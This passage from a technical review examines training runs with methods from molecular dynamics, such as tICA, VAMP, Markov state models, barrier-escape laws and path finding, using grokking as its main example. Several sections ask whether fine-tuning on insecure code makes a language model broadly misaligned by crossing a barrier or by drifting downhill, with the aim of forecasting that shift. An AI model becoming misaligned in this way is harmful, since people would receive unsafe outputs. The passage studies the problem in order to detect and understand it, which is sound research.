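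Their own method, the variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP), instead looks for pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ that maximise the correlation between $f(x_t)$ at the current state and $g(x_{t+\tau})$ at the later one. The best achievable correlations are the operator's singular values $\sigma_i$, and the VAMP-$r$ score is $\sum_i \sigma_i^r$. With $r=2$, the slow variable in the example contributes 0.81 to the score and the fast one 0.01.

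Because $f$ and $g$ can differ, VAMP also works for dynamics that are irreversible or change over time. According to *Machine Learning in Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecular Systems* (Kolloff and Olsson, 2022), the drawback is that singular values don't convert into timescales. Wu and Noé tested VAMP on a noisy one-dimensional system that jumps between two states. The sign of the leading non-constant function separated the states, and four components were enough to reproduce the transition probabilities to within 6.6%.

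A Markov state model describes the trajectory more coarsely, by sorting the states into clusters and counting how often the trajectory goes from each cluster to every other within $\tau$ steps. Dividing each row of counts by its total gives the transition matrix $T(\tau)$ that maximises the likelihood of the observed jumps. Its eigenvalues give implied timescales by the same formula as in tICA.

Alanine dipeptide stays in its two states for an average of 5.7 and 0.1 nanoseconds, so it leaves them at rates of 0.175 and 10 per nanosecond. A two-state model relaxes at the sum of these rates, which gives an implied timescale of about 0.098 nanoseconds. To check such a model, researchers compare $T(k\tau)$, counted directly, with $T(\tau)^k$. If the two disagree, the model is probably missing a slow process within its clusters.

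Building one of these models by hand involves choosing features, reducing their number, clustering and counting. *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2017) replaced all four steps with a neural network. A VAMPnet takes in the molecule's configurations at $t$ and $t+\tau$, is trained to maximise the VAMP score, and outputs the probability that the molecule is in each of a few states.

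### Attempts on training runs

In 2020, two groups applied Koopman operators to the weights of small networks. Dogra and Redman (2020), in *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory*, wanted to reduce the computation needed for training. They recorded the weights during part of training, fitted a matrix that maps each step's weights to the next step's, then applied it repeatedly in place of the optimiser. Fitting one matrix for the whole network would have taken too much computation, so they fitted a separate one for the weights leading into each node.

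For a network that solves differential equations, the median prediction error was about 0.4% of the distance the weights actually moved. This low error is less impressive because most of the weights were already moving in nearly straight lines. Dogra and Redman trained this network on a fixed batch of data, which removes the randomness. Every starting point therefore has a single outcome, and the committor can only be 0 or 1.

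Manojlović, Fonoberova and colleagues (2020), in *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, tracked the eigenvalues themselves while a network learned to classify handwritten digits. Important eigenvalues lay near 0 after 50 epochs (passes through the data) and gathered near 1 as the analysis included more of the run. They take this as a sign that training is approaching a fixed point, and suggest using it to decide when to stop. This sign is ambiguous for finding transitions, because a network that has finished learning and one in a metastable state would both have eigenvalues near 1.

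Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest to building a Markov state model of training in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They trained each of several networks with 40 random seeds and computed 14 metrics from the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size (the L2 norm) and their variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these sequences of metrics. The model assumes that a run is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint, that each state produces its own typical range of metrics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model means finding the ranges and transition probabilities that make the observed sequences most likely. They chose the number of states using a penalty on complexity.

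One task was modular addition with $p = 113$, on which the network groks. All runs started in state 1, where they memorised the training data, and reached low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went directly from state 1 to state 3, while others went through state 2 or through states 5 and 2. As runs left state 1, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations in those going directly to state 3, 0.59 in those going to state 2, and 2.08 in those going to state 5. The runs that generalised fastest therefore had a moderate fall in the norm.

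Hu and colleagues define a detour state as one that some runs skip and that is associated with slower learning in the runs that visit it. They found these states by regressing convergence time on the share of the run spent in each state. This analysis describes finished runs, and they say they aren't forecasting. Their preprocessing would also hinder forecasting, because it rescales each metric by its mean and spread over up to 1,000 checkpoints, including ones later than the checkpoint being rescaled.

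The approach could still give a committor. If some runs ended well and others badly, each hidden state $i$ would have a chance $q_i$ of leading to the bad outcome, and the transition probabilities $T_{ij}$ would determine it through

$$q_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,q_j,$$

with $q = 0$ in the good end state and $q = 1$ in the bad one. Hu and colleagues' outcome was the time to convergence, so they had no need for this step.

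Their results also show that whether chance affects the outcome depends partly on the optimiser and the architecture. All 40 training runs of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100 followed the same path through the states. When Hu and colleagues removed batch normalisation and residual connections, which stabilise training, the paths varied between seeds. In the grokking tasks, stabilising the training made runs with different seeds behave more alike and greatly shortened the delay before generalisation.

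None of these studies applied tICA or VAMP to a run in which a language model became misaligned. Suitable data exist, since Nghiem and colleagues recorded activation drift along seven directions every 10 steps. But a slow or dominant direction in such data could easily be an artefact.

### What a random walk looks like

A random walk is a good null model for a training trajectory because it has no metastable states and no preferred direction. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out the result of applying PCA to a random walk.

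Suppose each step is an independent random vector with an average squared length of 1. When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other. The inner product of the positions at steps $s$ and $t$ is then close to the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. PCA depends only on these inner products, so it gives practically the same picture for every such walk. Over a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ follows

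$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

with variance proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $\sum_k 1/k^2 = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the total variance. The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%. A researcher who finds that three components explain 83% of a training run has therefore found nothing that a random walk wouldn't produce.

The shape of the curves is misleading too. Half a cosine wave is flat at the start, steepest in the middle and flat again at the end, much like a transition between two stable states. A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola that turns around halfway through the run, even though nothing happened at that point.

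Steady drift also produces one dominant component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long random walk with constant drift, the first component aligns with the drift and the others look like those of a walk without it. Even weak drift can have this effect. If drift adds 0.1 per step to random steps of length 1, then after 1,000 steps it has moved the walker by 100, compared with about 32 for the random part, and the first component explains about 93% of the variance. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset persistently pushes the weights one way, so one would expect a single dominant direction with or without a transition.

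Real networks behave similarly. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained an image classifier, ResNet-50-v2, for 150,000 steps and applied PCA to stretches of 1,500 steps from the beginning, middle and end. The variances of the components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, as expected if there is drift.

A system in a valley can look like a free random walk for a while. Suppose each random step also removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the minimum. A walk that starts at the minimum then behaves like a free one for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, after which its distance from the minimum stays roughly constant. With $\alpha = 0.001$, that takes around 500 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code lasted 43 steps, so a run of that length would reveal the pull toward the minimum only in directions where $\alpha$ is above roughly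 0.01.

### Checks for chance

Chemists met this problem earlier. In 2000, Hess found the same cosines in simulations of proteins and proposed a measure of the resemblance, the cosine content, which *Structural Implications of Missense Point Mutations in Shwachman–Bodian–Diamond Syndrome Protein (SBDS)* uses to check its own simulations. For a component $p_k(t)$ over a run of length $n$, it is

$$c_k = \frac{2}{n}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^n \cos(\pi k t/n)\,p_k(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^n p_k(t)^2\,dt}.$$

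A perfect cosine has a cosine content of 1. A high value suggests the simulation has been too short for the protein to explore its stable shapes. But a direction with a high cosine content may still be meaningful, according to a teaching page from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry.

The warning matters for training because real changes also score high on this measure, so a high value does not rule out a transition. A straight-line drift has $c_1 \approx 0.99$, and a variable that jumps once, exactly halfway through the run, has $c_1 = 8/\pi^2 \approx 0.81$.

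Comparing independent runs is more informative. The leading directions of two unrelated random walks in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so clear agreement between runs must come from something they share. That could still be ordinary drift, because training on the same data pushes all the runs the same way.

tICA doesn't escape the problem. Schultze and Grubmüller (2021), in *Time-lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics*, found that random walks give the same cosines under tICA when the lag is short. At certain longer lags, the curves change abruptly to faster oscillations. The projections also contain clusters that look like metastable states, although a random walk has none. One microsecond of simulation of a large protein gave strikingly similar pictures.

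More seriously, their analysis shows that when a trajectory has as many dimensions as time steps, the tICA solution depends only on the number of steps and the lag, not on the trajectory itself. With that many dimensions, a weighted sum of the variables can be made to follow any curve, so tICA can always construct a very slow one. This problem applies to raw weights, because language models have millions of times more weights than checkpoints. Even nine summary variables are enough to cause it in a run with 10 checkpoints.

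### Xu's spectral edge

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, avoids part of the random-walk problem by analysing the changes between checkpoints instead of the positions. In the positions of a random walk, the largest singular value is about twice the second by chance. The changes in a random walk are independent, so in very many dimensions their singular values should be about equal.

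The method works as follows:

1. Take the last $W$ changes in the weights (10 in the main analysis) and stack them as the rows of a matrix.
2. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_W$, which measure how much movement there was along each of $W$ perpendicular directions.
3. Find the $k$ for which the ratio $\sigma_k/\sigma_{k+1}$ is largest. Xu calls this boundary the spectral edge, and counts the directions before it as signal and those after it as noise.
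4. Move the window forward by one checkpoint and repeat.

Xu first trained a 51-million-parameter language model on short stories, using four seeds and saving a checkpoint every 200 steps. The edge came after the second direction, where the ratio peaked at 1.75 on average. In all four seeds, this ratio rose while the model learned quickly, stayed high for a while and then collapsed around step 7,500.

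The result for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, is weaker. Xu switched the training data partway through and reports three signal directions, but chose the ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ because it correlated best with the loss on held-out text (0.87 in absolute value). That ratio averaged only about 1.08, and the rule in step 3 gave one or two directions, depending on the stage of training. The ratio changed within one or two checkpoints of the switch, though at this scale Xu sees no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly. In companion work, Xu reports that a similar collapse precedes grokking.

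The null model is also a problem because it wrongly assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which would make the singular values equal. The spread of the supposed noise values was hundreds of times larger than the equal-noise formula predicts, which Xu attributes to the way the Adam optimiser rescales the step for each weight. Some of the gap between signal and noise might therefore just separate stronger noise from weaker noise. Xu suggests estimating the shape of the noise from the optimiser's internal state. In chemistry, *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis* (Palese, 2015) applied a related tool, random matrix theory, to short protein simulations with a high cosine content.

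Even a perfect separation would find only the directions with the most coherent movement, but the outcome may depend on a direction that has very little of it. For example, a small shift near the top of a high barrier determines the outcome.

The method's random projection is useful regardless. It reduced each change to 100 numbers while preserving the key ratio for GPT-2 to within 5.7% on average. How many numbers are needed depends on the length of the window, not the size of the model, so researchers could record this kind of trajectory for a very large model using almost no storage.

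### One run with one transition

Averaging over time only makes sense if the early and late parts of a trajectory are samples of the same process. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues assume this by requiring a fixed long-run distribution of states and motion that looks the same forward and backward in time. Training has neither, because the loss mostly goes down and the learning rate usually changes on a schedule. For instance, the learning rate fell tenfold during Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's ResNet run. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold cut makes everything drift about ten times more slowly, so tICA would give longer timescales even if the loss landscape were the same throughout.

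A single transition causes a further problem. Consider a run of 1,000 steps and two variables, one that follows half a cosine wave, as a random walk would, and one that jumps from −1 to 1 at step 500. Applying the tICA formulas to each gives:

| Variable | $\lambda$ at lag 10 | Timescale | $\lambda$ at lag 100 | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a cosine wave | 0.9995 | about 20,000 steps | 0.94 | about 1,600 steps |
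| One sudden jump | 0.98 | about 490 steps | 0.78 | about 400 steps |

tICA would rank aimless wandering above the sudden change in behavior. At the shorter lag, it would also assign the wandering a timescale 20 times as long as the run itself. The standard check, repeating the calculation with different lags, does expose the wandering, because its timescale falls by a factor of 12. The jump passes this check fairly well, but its timescale is still not a property of the model. It is roughly half the length of the run, and would double if the same single jump occurred in the middle of a run twice as long.

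### What pooling runs can repair

More runs provide more transitions. Wu and Noé's covariance matrices are averages over pairs of states, so they can include pairs from many runs. If transitions happen at random at a constant rate, the uncertainty in the estimated rate is about 100% with one transition and about 10% with 100. Pooling runs also provides more states per variable, which is very important for tICA.

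*Variational Koopman models* (2016) shows how to reweight short molecular simulations that start out of equilibrium so that together they represent equilibrium. This requires a system that has an equilibrium, which a training run with a falling learning rate doesn't. VAMP doesn't need one, but it gives high scores to any predictable variable. A variable that counts the steps has a correlation of exactly 1 with its own later value, so VAMP would still rank shared drift first.

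Pooling runs can introduce a false slow variable. If each run starts from different random weights, some feature of those weights may identify the run and never change during training. That feature would have a lag correlation of 1 and an infinite implied timescale. Starting all the runs from the same checkpoint avoids this.

Researchers could make better use of many runs by comparing them at the same step. They would subtract the average over all runs at each step and compute the covariances across runs instead of over time. Every run has the same learning rate at a given step, and subtracting the average removes the drift they share. The remaining variation comes from differences in data order, which also make the committor uncertain. VAMP suits this calculation because it allows the distribution of states to change between $t$ and $t+\tau$.

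With 40 runs, the number of seeds Hu and colleagues used, the differences between runs span at most 39 directions, so the method would still need a short list of candidate variables, such as their 14 metrics or Nghiem and colleagues' seven traits. It also depends on the runs taking different paths. If they all became misaligned at about the same step, subtracting the average would remove the transition along with the drift.

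## Do training runs cross barriers?

A system that stays in one state for a long time and then jumps to another must have something that holds it back and noise that occasionally pushes it past. For molecules, these are an energy barrier and heat. In training, the noise comes from the random choice of examples, and whether there is a barrier depends on the shape of the loss. If a run has no barrier to cross, much of the chemists' theory does not apply.

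### The temperature of a training run

Suppose the slope of the loss on a single example varies around the average with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Averaging over a batch of $b$ examples reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/b$, so one step with learning rate $\epsilon$ adds random movement with variance $\epsilon^2\sigma^2/b$. Now measure time as the number of steps multiplied by $\epsilon$, so that plain downhill motion takes the same time at any learning rate. One unit of time contains $1/\epsilon$ steps, which add a variance of $\epsilon\sigma^2/b$ in total. Langevin motion, the physicists' model of a particle kicked about by heat, adds $2T$ per unit of time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simple training rule described earlier, therefore has an effective temperature of

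$$T = \frac{\epsilon\sigma^2}{2b}.$$

*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) derives the same ratio $\epsilon/b$ from the continuous-time limit, which exists only if the ratio stays fixed while $\epsilon$ and $b$ both shrink to zero. The limit is formal, since $b$ cannot be smaller than one example.

With a temperature in hand, the Kramers–Arrhenius law gives the average time to escape over a barrier of height $\Delta L$:

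$$\tau \approx \tau_0\, e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

If the barrier is $5T$ high, halving the learning rate halves $T$, so the barrier is now 10 times the new $T$. The escape then takes $e^5 \approx 150$ times as long, or about 300 times as many steps, because each step covers half as much time. The factor $\tau_0$ depends on the curvature of the loss at the bottom of the valley and at the pass. The usual formula for it fails if the valley has perfectly flat directions, which are common in neural networks. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) derives a version for such valleys, but still assumes uniform noise.

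### Where the analogy with heat fails

Real SGD noise is not uniform. With a squared-error loss, the slope for one example is its error times the slope of the network's output. The noise is therefore stronger where errors are larger, and strongest in directions where the output changes fastest. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived an approximate noise covariance near a minimum $w^*$,

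$$\Sigma(w) \approx \frac{2L(w)}{b}\,H(w^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Flat directions get almost no noise, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly is nearly frozen.

The noise also grows as the network climbs, which makes the rest of the climb easier. As a result, the escape time depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the bottom:

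$$\tau \propto \left[\frac{L_{\text{pass}}}{L_{\text{bottom}}}\right]^{\,b/(\epsilon h) + 1 - n/2}.$$

Here $h$ is the curvature at the bottom along the escape route and $n$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. A climb from 0.001 to 0.011 and one from 0.100 to 0.110 both cross a barrier 0.01 high, so they are equivalent under the Arrhenius law, but the logarithm of the ratio is 2.4 for the first and 0.095 for the second. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) had already found in one dimension that noise of this kind makes the escape time grow polynomially with barrier height instead of exponentially.

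The noise may also contain occasional very large kicks. If so, a valley's width would matter more than its depth, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). Researchers disagree about how common such kicks are and what causes them. For language models, one proposed cause is the very uneven frequency of words.

SGD also differs from a molecule in equilibrium in that it generally doesn't obey detailed balance, the condition that every movement is as frequent as its reverse. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) found that the weights keep circulating around the final solution, and *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) recovered detailed balance only in a special limit. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep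 Linear Networks* (2026) points out that SGD can also get stuck along a flat direction that a system in equilibrium would explore. So the loss at a point does not determine how often a run visits it, and researchers can't locate barriers from a map of visits the way chemists do.

Adaptive optimisers change the temperature. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. When noise dominates, that size is about $\sigma/\sqrt b$. The random part of a step is then about $\epsilon$ at any batch size, while the downhill part is $\epsilon\sqrt b/\sigma$ times the slope. This gives $T \approx \epsilon\sigma/(2\sqrt b)$, so quadrupling the batch only halves the temperature. Since $\sigma$ differs between weights, so does the temperature.

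### A network in a deliberate trap

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) made the most direct attempt to observe an escape, reported in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a deep linear network with 170 weights, which multiplies its input by three matrices in turn. Their data contained two features (independent patterns linking inputs to outputs), with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They also penalized the squared weights (an L2 penalty) with strength $\beta$.

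This penalty creates the barrier. Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a feature whose true strength is $s$. If the three matrices share the work equally, each contributes a factor $a^{1/3}$, and the feature's part of the loss is

$$E(a) = \tfrac12 (a-s)^2 + \tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,a^{2/3}.$$

Near $a=0$, the second term rises more steeply than the first falls, so the loss must increase before the network can learn the feature.

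To trap a network without the weaker of two features, Ersoy and Wiesner trained it at $\beta = 0.361$, just strong enough to erase that feature, and then continued at $\beta = 0.32$. The network took about 5,500 epochs to learn the weaker feature, which it did abruptly. A network that had lost both features took more than 10,000 epochs to learn them, one after the other. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

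They then measured escape times at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging over 50 seeds at each. Under the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the escape time is linear in $b/\epsilon$. The linear fit had $R^2 = 0.991$, and its slope implied an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but they calculated a barrier of only 0.003 along the lowest path.

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this fifty-fold gap to the other 169 directions, in most of which the valley is narrow and the pass is wide. This explanation doesn't work because curvature enters through $\tau_0$, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and because a wide pass makes escape faster.

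Part of the gap probably comes from the smaller number. With $s = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.32$, $E(a)$ peaks at $a \approx 0.09$, about 0.028 above its value at zero. Using this height reduces the gap to a factor of five. The rest could come from the temperature estimate, which uses the total noise over all directions, although only noise along the escape route helps the network cross the barrier. Overestimating the temperature inflates the estimated barrier by the same factor, which would be 170 if the noise were equal in all directions.

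The formula also implies that the escape at $\beta = 0.32$ raised the loss, from 0.320 in the trapped state to 0.340 afterward. Under the formula, learning the second feature lowers the loss only when $\beta$ is below about 0.295. Perhaps the code scales the loss or the penalty differently, but the barrier heights are uncertain until someone resolves this discrepancy.

The straight line is weaker evidence than its $R^2$ suggests. The power law of Mori, Ziyin and colleagues is also linear in $b/\epsilon$, so the plot cannot distinguish the two laws. It also rules out barrier-free motion less firmly than one might expect. Without a barrier, dividing the learning rate by ten multiplies the number of epochs by about ten, and a straight-line fit to that rule at the same five learning rates has $R^2 = 0.91$.

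In a last experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the grokking curve by training on 25 examples with $\beta = 0.0025$. The error on unseen data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. Noise probably contributed little to this delayed drop. The stated batch size was 64, so unless batches contained repeats, every batch was the whole training set and every step was deterministic. According to the formula, the barrier at this $\beta$ is also only about $10^{-8}$. The network may just have been slow to leave a nearly flat region.

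For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner rely on earlier findings that networks with sigmoid and tanh activations go through the same abrupt transitions when the L2 penalty changes. These findings make traps plausible in nonlinear networks, but the escape times all come from linear ones. Ordinary training may never enter the traps, since the randomly initialised network avoided them. Fine-tuning is closer to the trapping experiment because it also starts from weights shaped by an earlier loss.

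### Long delays without barriers

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir show in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that generalisation can be long delayed without noise or a barrier. They analysed smooth gradient descent with a weak L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$. The weights first move quickly to a set of minima of the training loss, then drift along this set towards smaller weights over a time of order $1/\lambda$. If the rule for modular addition needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, the network will generalise late. Halving $\lambda$ should roughly double the delay, and the batch size should barely affect it.

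The drift could also be random. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) models it as a random walk among the weights with zero training loss and calls the direction of travel a reaction coordinate. The walk faces an entropy barrier. The loss never rises along the way, but only a small part of a large region leads to the general solution, so the walk takes a long time to find it. In $t$ steps, steady descent covers a distance proportional to $t$, and a random walk covers a distance proportional to $\sqrt t$. Kozyrev assumes that both phases cover similar distances, which makes the grokking time the square of the memorising time. This is in line with the original experiments, where memorising took $10^3$ steps and grokking took $10^6$. But the argument also requires the downhill steps and the random steps to be about the same size. Kozyrev also adds uniform noise by hand, whereas SGD noise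 largely disappears once a network fits its data.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the entropy. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the table for $p = 67$. They defined the entropy $S$ of a given training loss and test accuracy as the logarithm of the volume of weights that produce them. Their sampler penalises combinations of loss and accuracy it has already visited, which pushes the network towards rarer ones, and the accumulated penalty converges to the entropy. For modular addition, the measurement took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU-hours.

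Two of the three tasks that Zhang, Shang and colleagues studied showed grokking. In both, the entropy had no dip between memorising and generalising networks at low training loss, so the free energy $L - TS$ has no barrier in these two variables. They compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools so quickly that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and only slowly settle. In their analogy, the optimiser reduces the training loss so fast that the gradients become tiny long before the network reaches the larger region where it generalises. When they held the overall size of the weights at 30, the delay before generalising mostly disappeared and training stayed close to the states of highest entropy.

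The result is convincing for this map, but test accuracy is an order parameter, and a map in two variables can hide a barrier, as the map in φ and ψ did for alanine dipeptide. Networks with 50% test accuracy might belong to two groups separated by a barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) also notes that an entropy analysis doesn't describe the dynamics directly.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues were disputing a claim in Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). That paper studies networks trained to equilibrium with added uniform noise, for which the Langevin picture holds by design. Its order parameter $\Phi$ is roughly the overlap between one neuron's weights and a feature of the correct rule. The probability of $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,\hat S(\Phi)}$, where $d$ measures the size of the input. In the simpler of the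 paper's two models, $\hat S$ has a single minimum at $\Phi = 0$ when data are scarce. With more data, separate minima appear near $\Phi = \pm 1$ and become equally deep.

Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the condensation of steam. In an intermediate phase, some neurons have learned the feature and others haven't, much as droplets coexist with vapour. Because $d$ multiplies $\hat S$, the barrier between the minima grows with $d$, and the time a neuron needs to cross it should grow exponentially.

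The two findings may be compatible. The networks and data were different, as Zhang, Shang and colleagues acknowledge. Rubin and colleagues also studied networks at equilibrium, varying the amount of data, the noise and the width, whereas grokking happens over time. If neurons cross barriers one by one, the whole network's test accuracy could still rise through a continuous series of states, and a map based on test accuracy would not show the individual barriers.

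### Does the transition sharpen with size?

Almost any smooth change can look abrupt at a single scale, so physicists use finite-size scaling, which compares systems of different sizes. A true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, while a smooth crossover does not.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this to modular addition. They used the prime $p$ as the size variable and kept the transformer the same. Their order parameter, $m$, is computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance of the network's internal representations of unseen examples. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the sum of the five largest eigenvalues to the sum of the rest, so it is high when a few patterns dominate the representations. They trained 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions $f$ (the share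 of the addition table used for training), and averaged $m$ over the end of each run.

From the spread of $m$ between seeds they computed a Binder-like cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

At a true transition, the curves of $U$ against $f$ for different primes should all cross near the same point. They crossed around $f = 0.390$, with a spread of 0.057. In a second set of runs, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed at about 0.418, with a spread of 0.019.

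Bi, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the largest fluctuations between seeds keep growing with $p$ as a power law, as they would at a true transition, or level off. The power law did better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score of how well models fit, by 11.4 points in the first set and 16.8 in the second. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence. However, they compared the power law with only one simple levelling-off formula, and the primes span less than a factor of eight.

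The measurements did not determine the order of the transition. Extrapolated to infinite $p$, the minimum of $U$ was 0.001 ± 0.157 in the first set, which hints at a continuous transition, and −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second, which hints at a first-order one. A first-order transition should split the seeds into two groups, but the values of $m$ formed a single peak at every condition near the crossing.

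The lack of a split between seeds matters for a reaction coordinate. If half the seeds had ended in one state and half in the other, chance would have decided between two distinct outcomes, and a committor could have given the probability of each. Bi and colleagues measured final states as a function of the amount of data, so the transition they found could be real even if no individual run crossed a barrier.

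### Paths between trained networks

Chemists who know two stable shapes of a molecule can look for the lowest pass between them with the nudged elastic band method. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted it to networks:

1. Place a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones.
2. Move each intermediate network downhill, but only at right angles to the chain. Otherwise they would all slide towards the two ends.
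3. Space the networks evenly along the chain again.
4. Check the loss between neighbours, and insert more networks where it is unexpectedly high. Repeat from step 2.

The highest loss on the final chain is an upper limit on the height of the pass. Finding one path takes about as much computation as training the network once.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues trained each of several image classifiers ten times, starting from different random weights, and connected the resulting networks. The table gives the average training loss for some of these networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image collections. An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100.

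| Network and data | At the minima | Highest on the path | Difference | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.69 |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 0.255 | 1.9 |

For the deeper networks on CIFAR-10, the loss barriers along the paths between minima are very low, and test error rises by at most half a percentage point. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues conclude that the minima lie in one connected low-loss region rather than in separate valleys.

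However, if noise shrinks along with the loss, as Mori, Ziyin and colleagues argue, the ratio in the last column determines how hard a barrier is to cross, and DenseNet's tiny barrier is harder to cross than the small network's much higher one. They derived their law for squared error, and these classifiers use a different loss, but they find that noise seems to scale with that loss too. A low path can also be so narrow that a run would hardly ever find it, which amounts to an entropy barrier.

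Fine-tuned versions of one model are easier to connect by a path of low loss than networks trained separately. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), models that branch from a common early checkpoint can often be joined by a straight path, while separately trained ones usually need a curved one. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) set up this straight-line test for two copies of a language model fine-tuned on different data or with different settings. The optimiser may also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a case in which the optimisers AdamW and Muon provably end up in low-loss regions separated by a barrier.

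An aligned and a misaligned model presumably differ more deeply than two image classifiers trained on the same pictures, but a difference in mechanism doesn't guarantee a barrier. During grokking, a network moves from memorising to generalising, which works by a different mechanism, and its training loss stays low while test accuracy rises. Among networks that have already grokked, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), whose title refers to geometry and not behavior, found paths on which the loss over the full table for $p = 97$ stayed below 0.0015.

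The same method could connect an aligned checkpoint to a misaligned one. The researcher would first need to choose which loss to measure along the path, since the two models were trained towards different goals.

### Fine-tuning changes the landscape

A barrier exists only relative to a particular loss. Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful examples replaces the loss that shaped it with a new one. The model initially gives the harmful answers a low probability, so the new loss slopes downward from the starting weights, and the model may become misaligned without crossing a barrier.

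In the double-well example $U = h(x^2-1)^2$, the model starts in the left valley and the new data add a steady pull $F$ to the right, so the loss becomes $U - Fx$. With $F = 0.5h$, the barrier falls from $h$ to about $0.55h$. Once $F$ exceeds about $1.54h$, the left valley disappears and no barrier remains. If the pull is only slightly stronger than that, the model moves slowly around $x = -0.58$, where the slope is almost zero, and then speeds up. A plateau followed by a sudden change is therefore not evidence of a barrier.

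There could still be barriers later in a run, despite this argument. A model might quickly reach a state where it writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, and stay there until noise carries it into broad misalignment. Runs as short as Schreiber and Goldstein's 43 steps leave little time for this to happen, but longer runs might leave enough. Experiments that push a model into misalignment and back could also reveal a barrier, if the model returns by a different route.

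Changing the noise is a more direct test than changing the learning rate, because it leaves the speed of downhill motion alone. These are the predictions for plain SGD:

| Change to the run | If noise carries the model over a barrier | If the model slides downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the data in every step | It stays where it is | Misalignment begins at about the same step |
| Double the batch size | The wait grows by a factor of $e^{\Delta L/T}$ under the Arrhenius law | Misalignment begins at about the same step |
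| Repeat with new data orders | Waiting times vary about as much as their average | Waiting times are nearly equal |

If models slide downhill without crossing a barrier, methods that assume long stays in stable states are no longer justified. Escape rates have no meaning without a stable state to escape from, and the timescales from a Markov state model would describe the schedule of the run. The nudged elastic band can still show whether a low path exists under a chosen loss, but it can't predict when a run will take that path.

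Restarting from checkpoints still works if the committor is redefined as $q(w,t)$, the chance that a run with weights $w$ at step $t$ is misaligned when training ends. The averaging rule and the counting of outcomes still apply.

A single slope would make $q$ equal to 1 throughout and leave nothing to predict. But a slope can fork, with one branch leading to a model that has learned only the narrow task and the other to a broadly misaligned one. Small differences in data order would then decide the outcome near the fork, even if neither branch has a barrier. A useful coordinate would measure which side of the fork the model is on, and how far it has moved downhill could be irrelevant.

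## Which quantities track or foretell grokking?

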